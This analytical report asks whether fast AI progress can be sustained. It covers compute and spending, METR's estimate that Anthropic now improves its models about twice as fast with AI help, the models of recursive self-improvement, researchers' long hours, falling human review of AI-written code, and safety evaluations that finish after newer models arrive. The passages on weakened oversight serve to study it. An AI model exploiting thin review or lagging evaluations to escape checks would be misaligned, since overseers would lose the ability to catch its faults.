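The main version of the model assumes that only compute limits the search for better algorithms. That is a strong assumption, since a laboratory with many chips and no researchers would discover very little. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add the number of researchers as a second input. They use an earlier estimate for OpenAI that weights labour at about two-thirds and compute at about one-third, and assume that the number of researchers keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

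At first sight this is odd, because labour is now the more important of the two inputs to research. It changes little because staff were growing much more slowly than compute in the first place, and because less training compute hurts progress however many researchers there are. With faster growth in staff, the result moves further from 50%. The next table uses the appendix's formula, with compute growth falling from fourfold to twofold a year:

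| Growth in research labour | Slowdown in the growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Labour doesn't matter | 50% |
| 1.6-fold a year (OpenAI's staff) | 43% |
| 2.7-fold a year (Anthropic's staff) | 37% |

Anthropic's headcount grew 2.7-fold in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express, though the figure includes salespeople and lawyers. No company can grow at that rate for long. A company that can't afford more chips probably can't afford many more researchers either, and if growth in both slows equally, the estimate returns to 50%.

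The assumption holds up fairly well for human researchers, but it would fail if research labour grew much faster. In this formula, labour growing 6.7-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold would cancel the compute slowdown. Hiring can't produce that growth, but AI systems that take over research work might, although they need compute themselves. The formula also assumes that labour can replace experiments without limit. If researchers have to wait for the results of large experiments, extra labour would help less than the formula implies.

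### What slower spending would do to progress

If spending on AI chips grows 77% a year and the compute sold grows 2.5-fold, as Epoch AI found, compute per dollar must be improving by about 41% a year. The next table holds that improvement constant, varies the growth of spending, and applies the main version of the model:

| Yearly growth in spending | Four companies' capex in 2030 | Yearly growth in compute | Progress compared with now |
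|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | $7.1 trillion | 2.5-fold | 100% |
| 50% | $3.7 trillion | 2.1-fold | 82% |
| 25% | $1.8 trillion | 1.8-fold | 62% |
| 0% | $0.7 trillion | 1.4-fold | 38% |

These numbers are rough because capex includes land and buildings, and the four companies don't buy all the world's AI chips. Growth of 25% seems much easier to finance than 50%, and it would slow progress to about 60% of its current rate, or 70% if research staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year.

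Giving training a larger share of all chips would delay the slowdown, but a company short of cash would be tempted to move chips from research to serving customers, which brings in money sooner. Most of Anthropic's compute goes to research and internal use, so it has the most room to cut there.

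## Can AI systems that do AI research keep the pace up?

If developers can't buy chips fast enough to keep up the pace, AI systems might compensate by helping to find better methods. This seems to have begun at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for most of the gain. But the best available calculation suggests that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is still too weak for progress to keep speeding up without more chips and people.

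### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

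METR's team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and records of the company's spending on running AI agents. The team did not try the unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to them. The Indian Express lists three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

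METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic then removed what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the removed details would show other developers how to go faster.

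Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

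### How firm is the factor of two?

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) presents these two numbers as the ends of a range, and Mowshowitz presents them as a confidence interval. In the wording he quotes, METR gives no probability for either number.

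Most of the public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

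That assumption matters a lot because the index has no natural unit. Solving a few more of the hardest tasks counts as a large gain if those tasks lie far apart on the scale, but a small one if they lie close together. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration to explain. Including other developers' models gives 1.4, and METR could not tell whether that figure is closer to the truth or too low.

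The estimate has tended to rise as newer models were included. Mowshowitz recalls that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. The equivalent document for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and adding the latest unreleased models raised it to 1.9. If the estimate had reflected a single unusually strong model, it would probably have shrunk as later models fell back towards the old trend.

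METR sees reasons why the estimate may still be too high. The index covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade, and Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is concerned "messy" work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a later return to normal look like acceleration. However, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. Some acceleration seems likely, but a factor of 1.4 is about as defensible as a factor of two.

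### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Better methods then have a great deal to explain. The model of Whitfill, Snodin and Becker gives a sense of how much, if training compute keeps doubling twice a year:

| Pace of progress | Doublings of effective compute | From training compute | From better methods | Yearly gain from methods |
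|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 3.9 | 2 | 1.9 | 3.7-fold |
| 1.4 times as fast | 5.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 11-fold |
| Twice as fast | 7.8 | 2 | 5.8 | 56-fold |

A 56-fold gain in efficiency in one year is hard to believe. The model may be wrong for Anthropic, since its figures come from older AI models by other developers. Anthropic may also have trained its AI models on tasks like those in the index, which would raise their scores without making training much more efficient in general. METR saw the company's estimates of algorithmic progress, which might have answered this, but Anthropic redacted them.

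METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, that guess implies it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor. That is plausible, since the company's headcount grew 2.7-fold in a year.

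So far, AI mostly helps human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described early "signs of life".

### Why 12 times the productivity means only twice the pace

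In October, Anthropic staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. Staff could have answered honestly both times even if progress only doubled, because AI doesn't speed up every part of the work.

Suppose AI does a share p of the work s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

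overall speed = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI speeds up 55% of the work 12-fold, a 100-hour project now takes 45 hours for the unchanged part and 4.6 hours for the rest. The total is just under 50 hours, so the project runs about twice as fast.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share runs 6 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 55% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
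| 80% | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 7.7 | 20 |

If AI speeds up 55% of research work, raising that speedup from 6-fold to 12-fold makes research overall only about 9% faster. Even an infinitely fast AI would add little more, because at 12-fold people already spend nine-tenths of their time on work it doesn't speed up. Extending AI's help to 80% of the work does much more. Whether AI can keep the pace up therefore depends heavily on the parts of research it still does badly, such as judging which experiments are worth running.

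The 55% is an illustration, since nobody has published the real share. The 12 is also very rough, because it comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of such a survey, objecting to the sample size and the framing of the questions.

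In METR's own survey (2026), the answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. People said AI tools made them three times as fast at the median, but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. Someone who finishes three minor jobs in the time one used to take has tripled their speed, but they may previously have skipped two of those jobs as not worth doing.

Counts of code have a similar problem. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) still argues that, under every standard economic model he tried, eight times the code implies that researchers' total output more than doubled. His argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him.

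A reply to Kwa's note on LessWrong gives the example of a team that used to spend half its time writing code, on projects that each need a fixed amount of code. If writing code took no time, the team could finish twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that people are writing more code per project, perhaps to test ideas they would once have dropped. If they find good ideas about as often as before, most of the extra code adds little.

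Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a stricter test to claims of this kind. It takes the estimate to mean that the company would be just as happy without AI if all its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. It concludes that the company is very unlikely to value the two equally.

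### What the developers report about themselves

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company's own models made these ratings. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from the data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that the research may be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

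The projection depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-curve through the same points passes 90% around February 2027. Neither accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are the hardest to hand over, and the productivity table shows how much those tasks can matter.

Anthropic has been cautious, perhaps too cautious, in describing how much AI speeds up its research. In August, it said in the public version of its risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the company had already passed that level. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the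 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at the company's own research tasks. This success rate is also self-reported, and OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

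Ramez Naam, who found slower growth in these agents' horizons at 80% success, doubts that such results point to runaway progress. A simple example supports his call for reliability. Suppose a task takes a person six hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and the person redoes every failure. At 35% success, the rate OpenAI reported in October for tasks of this length, each task takes the person 4.9 hours on average, so the agent makes the work only 1.2 times as fast. At 80% success the work would be 2.7 times as fast, and at 95%, 4.6 times.

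Naam's results are compatible with METR's finding, because researchers can get a lot from an unreliable assistant if they choose its tasks well. But his objection counts against extrapolating from an assistant to a system that does research alone.

### When would the acceleration feed itself?

AI can speed up a company's research, but progress can still slow when the company stops getting more chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out what it would take to avoid that slowdown. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps getting faster while training compute, the number of researchers and every other outside input stay fixed. They prefer this term to "recursive self-improvement", which, as two of them explain in a note for METR (2026), some people use for any feedback from AI to its own development and others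 only for a fully automated process.

Their basic model has two feedback loops. Better algorithms directly make further improvements easier or harder to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

a + b × c > 1

where a is the direct effect of 1% better algorithms on the number of improvements found per year, in per cent. A 1% improvement in algorithms also raises AI capability by c per cent, and each 1% of capability raises the number of improvements by b per cent. The sum has to exceed 1 because growth is relative. If algorithms are 1% better but improvements come only 0.8% faster, the growth rate falls.

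In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, so steady progress has needed ever more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that the direct effect is too weak by itself. With invented values of *a* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.5, the sum exceeds 1 only if *b* is above 1.2, meaning that AI finds improvements more than 1.2% faster for each 1% gain in capability. If *b* is 0.6, the sum is only 0.7.

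A sum below 1 can still have a large effect. If S stands for the sum, the growth of algorithms settles at a steady rate:

growth of algorithms = (contribution of growing outside inputs) / (1 − S)

Without help from AI, S in this example is 0.4 and the divisor is 0.6. With AI, S is 0.7 and the divisor is 0.3, so algorithms eventually improve twice as fast for the same growth in staff and compute. Anthropic's pace could have doubled in this way, and it could stay doubled without accelerating indefinitely. But the faster pace would still depend on staff and compute continuing to grow.

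Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the condition holds if each additional ECI point raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents launched. Research productivity would have to double at least every five points to meet the condition, but it seems to double about every eight.

This is much too rough to settle the question. The two researchers writing for METR call the calibration "very loose" and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, which may be as inflated as other such reports. In METR's survey, people estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The index rose by about 14 points over that year, so the multiplier grew by roughly 3% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues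 see ample evidence that the return has been rising, and their paper came out before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

Full automation would not guarantee an explosion either, although the mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. In this model, there is no explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if some other input runs short. The strength of the feedback can also change as AI improves, so progress could accelerate by itself for a while and then fizzle out.

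### What could stop it?

Cunningham and colleagues say several things could weaken the feedback. Data may run short, or researchers may have more ideas than chips to test them on. AI agents also need computing power, and they may still need people with the judgement to choose good research questions. AI might also become very good at optimising its own training without improving as much at other valuable work. Its scores on AI research benchmarks would then rise far faster than its usefulness to people outside AI research.

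METR looked for bottlenecks inside Anthropic and found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would seriously hold back further progress over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

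Many readers took the assessment as a reason to expect faster progress. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was less surprised, but writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though the size of the effect is hard to determine.

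The 12 months covered by METR's finding end in about October 2027. On current trends, the largest training runs would reach 10% of the world's AI chips no more than a few months later, and spending on new chips will probably grow more slowly from 2028. Anthropic can therefore still expect plenty of new compute during those 12 months. The finding provides little evidence about whether AI could keep progress going once growth in compute slows, when it would depend much more on the feedback.

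## How long can the people and organisations keep working this hard?

Some staff at frontier developers say they work 70 to 100 hours a week. Few people can keep that up for years, but research on long hours suggests that a company would lose little output if its staff cut back to about 50. A shortage of staff with experienced judgement may be a tighter limit than working hours, because AI tools can produce work faster than a company can train people to check it.

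### How many hours do people work?

*AI Employees Put In 100 Hour Work Weeks As Pressure For Results* (Olson and Bobrowsky, *Wall Street Journal*, October 2025) reported that top researchers and executives at the biggest AI laboratories regularly worked 80 to 100 hours a week. The article quotes Josh Batson of Anthropic, Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind and Aparna Chennapragada of Microsoft by name, but doesn't say how many other people the reporters spoke to.

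Only a fairly small group works like this, mainly people who improve the core models or build new capabilities into products. Many told the reporters that the pace had worn them down, but that they chose it. Card data from the expense-management company Ramp show that restaurants in the San Francisco area received far more Saturday orders than in previous years. This suggests more weekend work, but it can't show how long people stayed at work or how many worked at frontier developers.

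The BBC published interviews on 10 August 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Is Said to Boost Work Efficiency*. A former OpenAI employee worked at least 70 hours most weeks before leaving in 2025, according to TechSpot's summary of their account. Staff also described development pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic that last for weeks and require more than 90 hours of work a week, or about 13 hours every day.

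Reporter.gr's *Τεχνολογικοι κολοσσοί λένε ότι τεχνητή νοημοσύνη σημαίνει λιγότερη δουλειά*, a Greek version of the BBC article, describes four individual sources: the former OpenAI employee, a current and a former Meta employee, and Amin Shali, who left Google in May. It doesn't give the number of people the 90-hour figure is based on.

Neither article uses a representative survey, and there seems to be no public one. People with extreme schedules are more likely to interest a journalist, and some may overstate their hours. *My $2.25 billion exit taught me that Silicon Valley's obsession with 100-hour* (Filev, 2025) calls many claims of 100-hour weeks exaggerations or "unsustainable anomalies", though Filev runs an AI startup and offers his experience rather than data. Fortune (2025) reports that in February 2025 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told staff working on its Gemini models that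 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. If a demanding founder recommends 60 hours, the typical week is probably well below 80.

### What do long hours do to output?

The best-known evidence comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) reanalysed records of about 210 workers in four groups, mostly from 1916. The records give 122 weekly observations, with average hours ranging from 24 to 72.5. The factories paid most workers by the piece, so they kept good counts of output.

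Pencavel treats a worker's useful labour as hours multiplied by effort per hour. If effort falls as the week gets longer, each extra hour adds less, and eventually nothing. In his data, output was proportional to hours below 49 a week. Above 49, it rose more and more slowly and peaked at about 63 hours.

A simple formula reproduces this pattern. Let each hour up to 49 produce one unit, and let the gain from a further hour shrink steadily to zero at 63. For a week of H hours, where H is 49 or more:

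output = H − (H − 49)² / 28

| Hours per week | Output | Gain from one more hour |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 49 | 49 | 1.0 |
| 56 | 54.3 | 0.5 |
| 63 | 56 | 0 |
| 70 | 54.3 | −0.5 |

Estimated output peaks at 63 hours a week and then falls as quickly as it rose, so a worker at 70 hours produces no more than one at 56. But the evidence for that fall comes from only a few weeks of data, and Pencavel more cautiously interprets the data as showing that output hardly changes with extra hours above 60.

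For the same number of hours, workers also produced about 10% less in weeks without a free Sunday. Pencavel estimates that a 48-hour week over six days produced slightly more than a 70-hour week over seven.

It's unclear how far this applies to AI research. Pencavel warns that he had little data, that wartime was unusual, and that fatigue sets in at different points in different jobs. In a second data set, on 43 women doing another job, output stayed proportional to hours, though most of them worked 45 hours a week or less. His figures may also understate the damage from long hours, because people who fell ill dropped out of the data.

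Some differences favour longer hours in research. Someone watching a training run may spend part of the day waiting, which is less tiring than handling heavy shells. Speed is also valuable in itself when several companies are chasing the same result. If finishing two weeks before a rival is worth a lot, a company may accept very low output from its staff's last hours.

Exhaustion reduces output in factory work, but in research it may also lead people to spend months on the wrong idea. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, makes this argument in Interconnects' *Burning out*. He finds that exhaustion makes his thinking narrower and less creative, and makes him worse at spotting technical dead ends. This is one researcher's impression of his own work, but such mistakes would be expensive at a frontier developer. If poor choices wasted another 5% of Anthropic's research and internal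 compute, estimated at $5.9 billion a quarter, they would cost about $300 million a quarter.

### Can a company sprint again and again?

The 90-hour weeks that the BBC reported happen during pushes before a release. Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) distinguishes a burst of work from a regular 72-hour week. The wartime committee that commissioned the munitions research similarly thought that Sunday work raised output only for "quite short and isolated periods".

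How much a sprint adds to total output depends on what happens afterwards. *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (Pencavel, 2016) examines the hypothesis that people who don't recover from a long week do worse in the weeks that follow. If that holds for researchers, a team that works 90 hours a week for six weeks will get less done the next month, which offsets some of the sprint's gains, and it will need a quiet month to recover.

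Quiet months between launches may have become rare. In 2026, Anthropic has launched full-size models about three times as often as in 2024. If the same people had to push for several weeks before every launch, they would hardly ever rest. But different teams may take turns, in which case we can't infer much about any one person's year from the shorter gaps between launches.

The two sets of interviews appeared ten months apart and describe similar hours, and measured progress didn't slow in between. So the companies can keep up this pace for at least most of a year. This is weak evidence about whether they could do so for five years, and it doesn't show whether the same people were still doing the work.

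### Who leaves, and who takes their place?

Several prominent people changed jobs in 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she had co-founded, saying the role was taking a toll on her health. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year.

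A few days later, The Information reported that Weng was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. When people move between companies like this, the field keeps most of their skill but loses some time, because departures interrupt projects and unsettle colleagues. Famous moves are also a poor measure of turnover, since the press rarely covers researchers who stay. The retention rate for ordinary technical staff, together with the share who leave the field altogether, would be a much better indicator of burnout.

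Companies pay heavily to attract researchers. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has offered multimillion-dollar packages, and Axios reports that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before a stock market listing. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that new staff are joining for the money. High pay can keep tired people at work, but it can also make them rich enough to stop working. Some have carried on so far, and several of Olson and Bobrowsky's sources said they hadn't had time to spend their new fortunes. Anthropic's listing in November may be a better test once its staff can sell their shares.

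Anthropic's headcount grew 2.7-fold in the year to September 2026, so hiring has easily outpaced any plausible rate of departures. But growth this fast leaves the average employee with little experience at the company. Even if nobody had left, 63% of employees (1.7 of every 2.7) would have been there for less than a year. If a tenth of the original staff had left, the share would be 67%. If headcount had instead grown 1.6-fold, the rate Whitfill and colleagues assumed for OpenAI, the share would be 38% with no departures.

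Even excellent new staff may not know which ideas the company has already tried, or why its code looks the way it does. They learn much of this from longer-serving colleagues, whose time is already scarce. Hiring from a rival helps, though Lambert sees it as a brief shortcut that can't replace a good team culture.

### Why don't more people mean proportionally more progress?

A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk to each other. Ten people form 45 pairs. If the team grows 2.7-fold, to 27 people, it contains 351 pairs, nearly eight times as many. Sensible companies limit who needs to consult whom by dividing people into smaller teams, but then somebody has to fit the teams' work together.

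Model training makes this pace harder to sustain because many people's work has to be combined into one product. Lambert recalls that when ChatGPT came out, training after pretraining had perhaps two or three clearly separate stages. Developers now merge and sequence many intermediate versions of a model. Processes that one or two people used to manage now need whole teams, all trying to get their improvements into a few models a year. Lambert sees about as many promising improvements as a year earlier, but each takes more effort or more chips. He now thinks people will limit AI companies more than money will.

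According to PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, Meta cut roughly 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025. Its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in a memo that a smaller team would need "fewer conversations" to reach a decision and that each remaining person would be "more load-bearing". A smaller team may well decide faster, but every resignation or illness disrupts it more.

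### Who checks what AI writes?

AI tools also add to the load on experienced staff. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague checks before it joins the shared code. When AI helps programmers write more changes, their colleagues have more to check.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company isn't a frontier developer, but it gave its staff unlimited AI tools and told them to double their output of merged pull requests. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Including those from new staff, total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

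Reviewers kept up by looking less closely. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The next table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89 | 211 |
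| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any human | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more in total, but the amount of code that no colleague had checked grew ninefold. Automated tools reviewed much of that code. The share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company didn't see an obvious drop in quality. Developers reversed about the same share of changes as before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden decline, but they point out that both measures miss some defects and long-term maintenance problems. Reversals might be an even less reliable sign of quality in AI training, where a small numerical mistake can make a model slightly worse without causing a visible failure.

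Public AI research code shows a milder version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds from traces of AI that at least 17% of pull requests were AI-assisted by the end of the period. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when contributors are weighted more evenly, so a few very active people may account for most of it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so their earlier habits explain part of the difference.

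The problem is probably worse for frontier developers. Suppose their engineers once spent 8 hours of a 40-hour week reviewing code. If the amount of code then grew eightfold, as Anthropic reports for its own engineers, reviewing it with the same care would take 64 hours a week. The engineers would have to check less of it, check it less carefully or leave much of the checking to AI.

### Can rotation or AI agents relieve people?

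Rotation is the simplest remedy, and developers already use it for some tasks. Olson and Bobrowsky describe "captains" who closely monitor a model's outputs for a short period before somebody else takes over. The munitions data suggest that dividing the same hours among more people could increase output. Four people working 70 hours a week and five working 56 both total 280 hours. In the simple formula, a person produces 54.3 units at either 56 or 70 hours, so the five produce 25% more than the four. They would lose that advantage only if the extra coordination reduced their output by at least a fifth.

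A monitoring shift is fairly easy to hand over, but a half-finished research idea is much harder because so much of it is in one person's head. Companies also can't always find another suitable person. Meta moved existing employees onto AI teams, sometimes giving them so little choice that staff called it being "drafted", though it has reportedly softened this approach since.

Chennapragada wants AI to work the extra hours. "That 24/7 is not you," she said. "It should be your AI." But it isn't clear that AI has shortened people's working weeks so far. A UC Berkeley study followed workers at an American technology company for eight months and found that those who used AI worked faster, took on more tasks and worked later into the day, partly because they had to check its output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

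This looks more like a choice than a technical limit. Managers and staff can use the time AI saves to rest or to do more work, and competition pushes them towards doing more. Fortune (2026) reports that the Berkeley researchers recommend deliberate pauses and protected time for focused work. If the munitions formula held for research, cutting the working week from 70 hours to 50 would reduce each person's output by about 8%. That loss is small compared with the doubling of pace that METR estimates at Anthropic.

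Agents can also help with review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of developers had used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, but at most 23% had let it write review comments on its own. When AI tools commented on code the developers were reviewing, 89% checked whether the comments were valid. AI therefore saves reviewers some reading but gives them comments to verify. Letting it review alone would save much more time, but someone would first have to show that it catches important mistakes.

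## Can safety work keep up with a sustained fast pace?

Only some safety work can keep up. With more chips and help from AI, developers can run automated tests and some safety experiments much faster. Outside reviews, security upgrades and laws still take weeks to years. In 2026, Anthropic finished new models before outsiders had finished reviewing the company's earlier work.

### Which safety work can go faster?

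A developer can test how a model responds to dangerous requests by sending it 100,000 of them and having a second model grade the answers. With ten times as many chips, the test takes about a tenth of the time. AI agents can also write the test code and sort the results. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August 2026, and that several teams there had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now handle much of that work. Fortune's reporting covers research of all kinds, but safety researchers can use the same tools.

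Other safety work takes time that more chips can't shorten. Some faults appear only after many people have used a model for weeks. Outside reviewers must agree on access, read records and interview busy staff. Security upgrades may force whole departments to change how they work, and Anthropic expects many goals in its safety roadmap to need similar company-wide effort. Legislation takes even longer. As late as November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) offered only "an early outline" of possible legislation on frontier AI.

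### When a new model arrives before the tests are finished

Suppose a full evaluation takes eight weeks and a developer finishes a new model every seven. With one team, the second evaluation starts a week late, the third two weeks late, and so on. After a little over a year, the team starts testing the eighth model on the day the ninth arrives.

The developer could cut the evaluation to seven weeks. The cut would probably fall on open-ended exploration, because nobody can say in advance what it would find. Or the developer could hire a second team and overlap the evaluations, giving each team a comfortable 14 weeks for eight weeks of work. But however many teams it hired, the results for each model would still come a week after its successor, too late to improve that successor. A six-week evaluation would leave a week to act on the results.

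As models take on longer tasks, testing them takes longer too. Suppose a team has eight weeks to test a model and spends six of them arranging access, reading records of what the model did and discussing the findings. That leaves two weeks for four half-week rounds of tests. The team designs each round using the results of the last, so it can't run the rounds in parallel. Adding machines lets the team run more tasks in each round but doesn't shorten any single task.

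| Length of one test round | Full evaluation | Teams needed | Newer models by the time it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a week | 8 weeks | 2 | 1 |
| 1 week | 10 weeks | 2 | 1 |
| 2 weeks | 14 weeks | 2 | 2 |
| 4 weeks | 22 weeks | 4 | 3 |

If AI help made the half-week rounds ten times as fast, the evaluation would take 6.2 weeks and be done before the next model arrived. But if the same help let the developer finish models twice as often, one would arrive every 3.5 weeks, and the six weeks of human work alone would be longer than that gap.

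Long tasks take even more machine time to test when failures are rare. If 3,000 runs produce no failures, testers can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. With 1,000 machines and half-hour tasks, those runs take an hour and a half. With four-day tasks, they occupy all the machines for 12 days.

### Why a steady pace and a burst strain safety work differently

A steady pace is predictable, so a developer that expects a new model every seven weeks for years can hire and train a second team and plan its security work around the schedule. The strain comes from slow institutions and the lack of any quiet period. A law that takes two years to pass would take effect about 15 models after drafting began. Staff who want to rebuild an outdated test or investigate an earlier failure always have another model to work on.

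A burst of new models overwhelms existing evaluation teams. If six models arrive four weeks apart and each takes eight weeks to evaluate, a single team finishes three in 24 weeks and has another 24 weeks of work left. A second team would have prevented the backlog, but the burst might end before the new staff could help. If the burst ends because money or chips run short, the first team can catch up over the next half-year, and the delay does no harm as long as the developer keeps the untested models out of use. If the burst ends in automated research instead, the team won't have a slow period in which to catch up.

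The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks the quiet periods between releases are already disappearing. He says these buffers used to arise automatically because humans worked slowly. They gave researchers time to probe new models and design better tests, and gave everyone else time to secure their computer systems. He wants companies and governments to create such buffers deliberately before AI automates the whole research process.

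### How much time do testers get?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with its newest models. GPT-4's testers had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Both accounts can be true, because automation shortens the work that depends on computing power but may not speed up the discovery of a problem that takes a person two months to come across.

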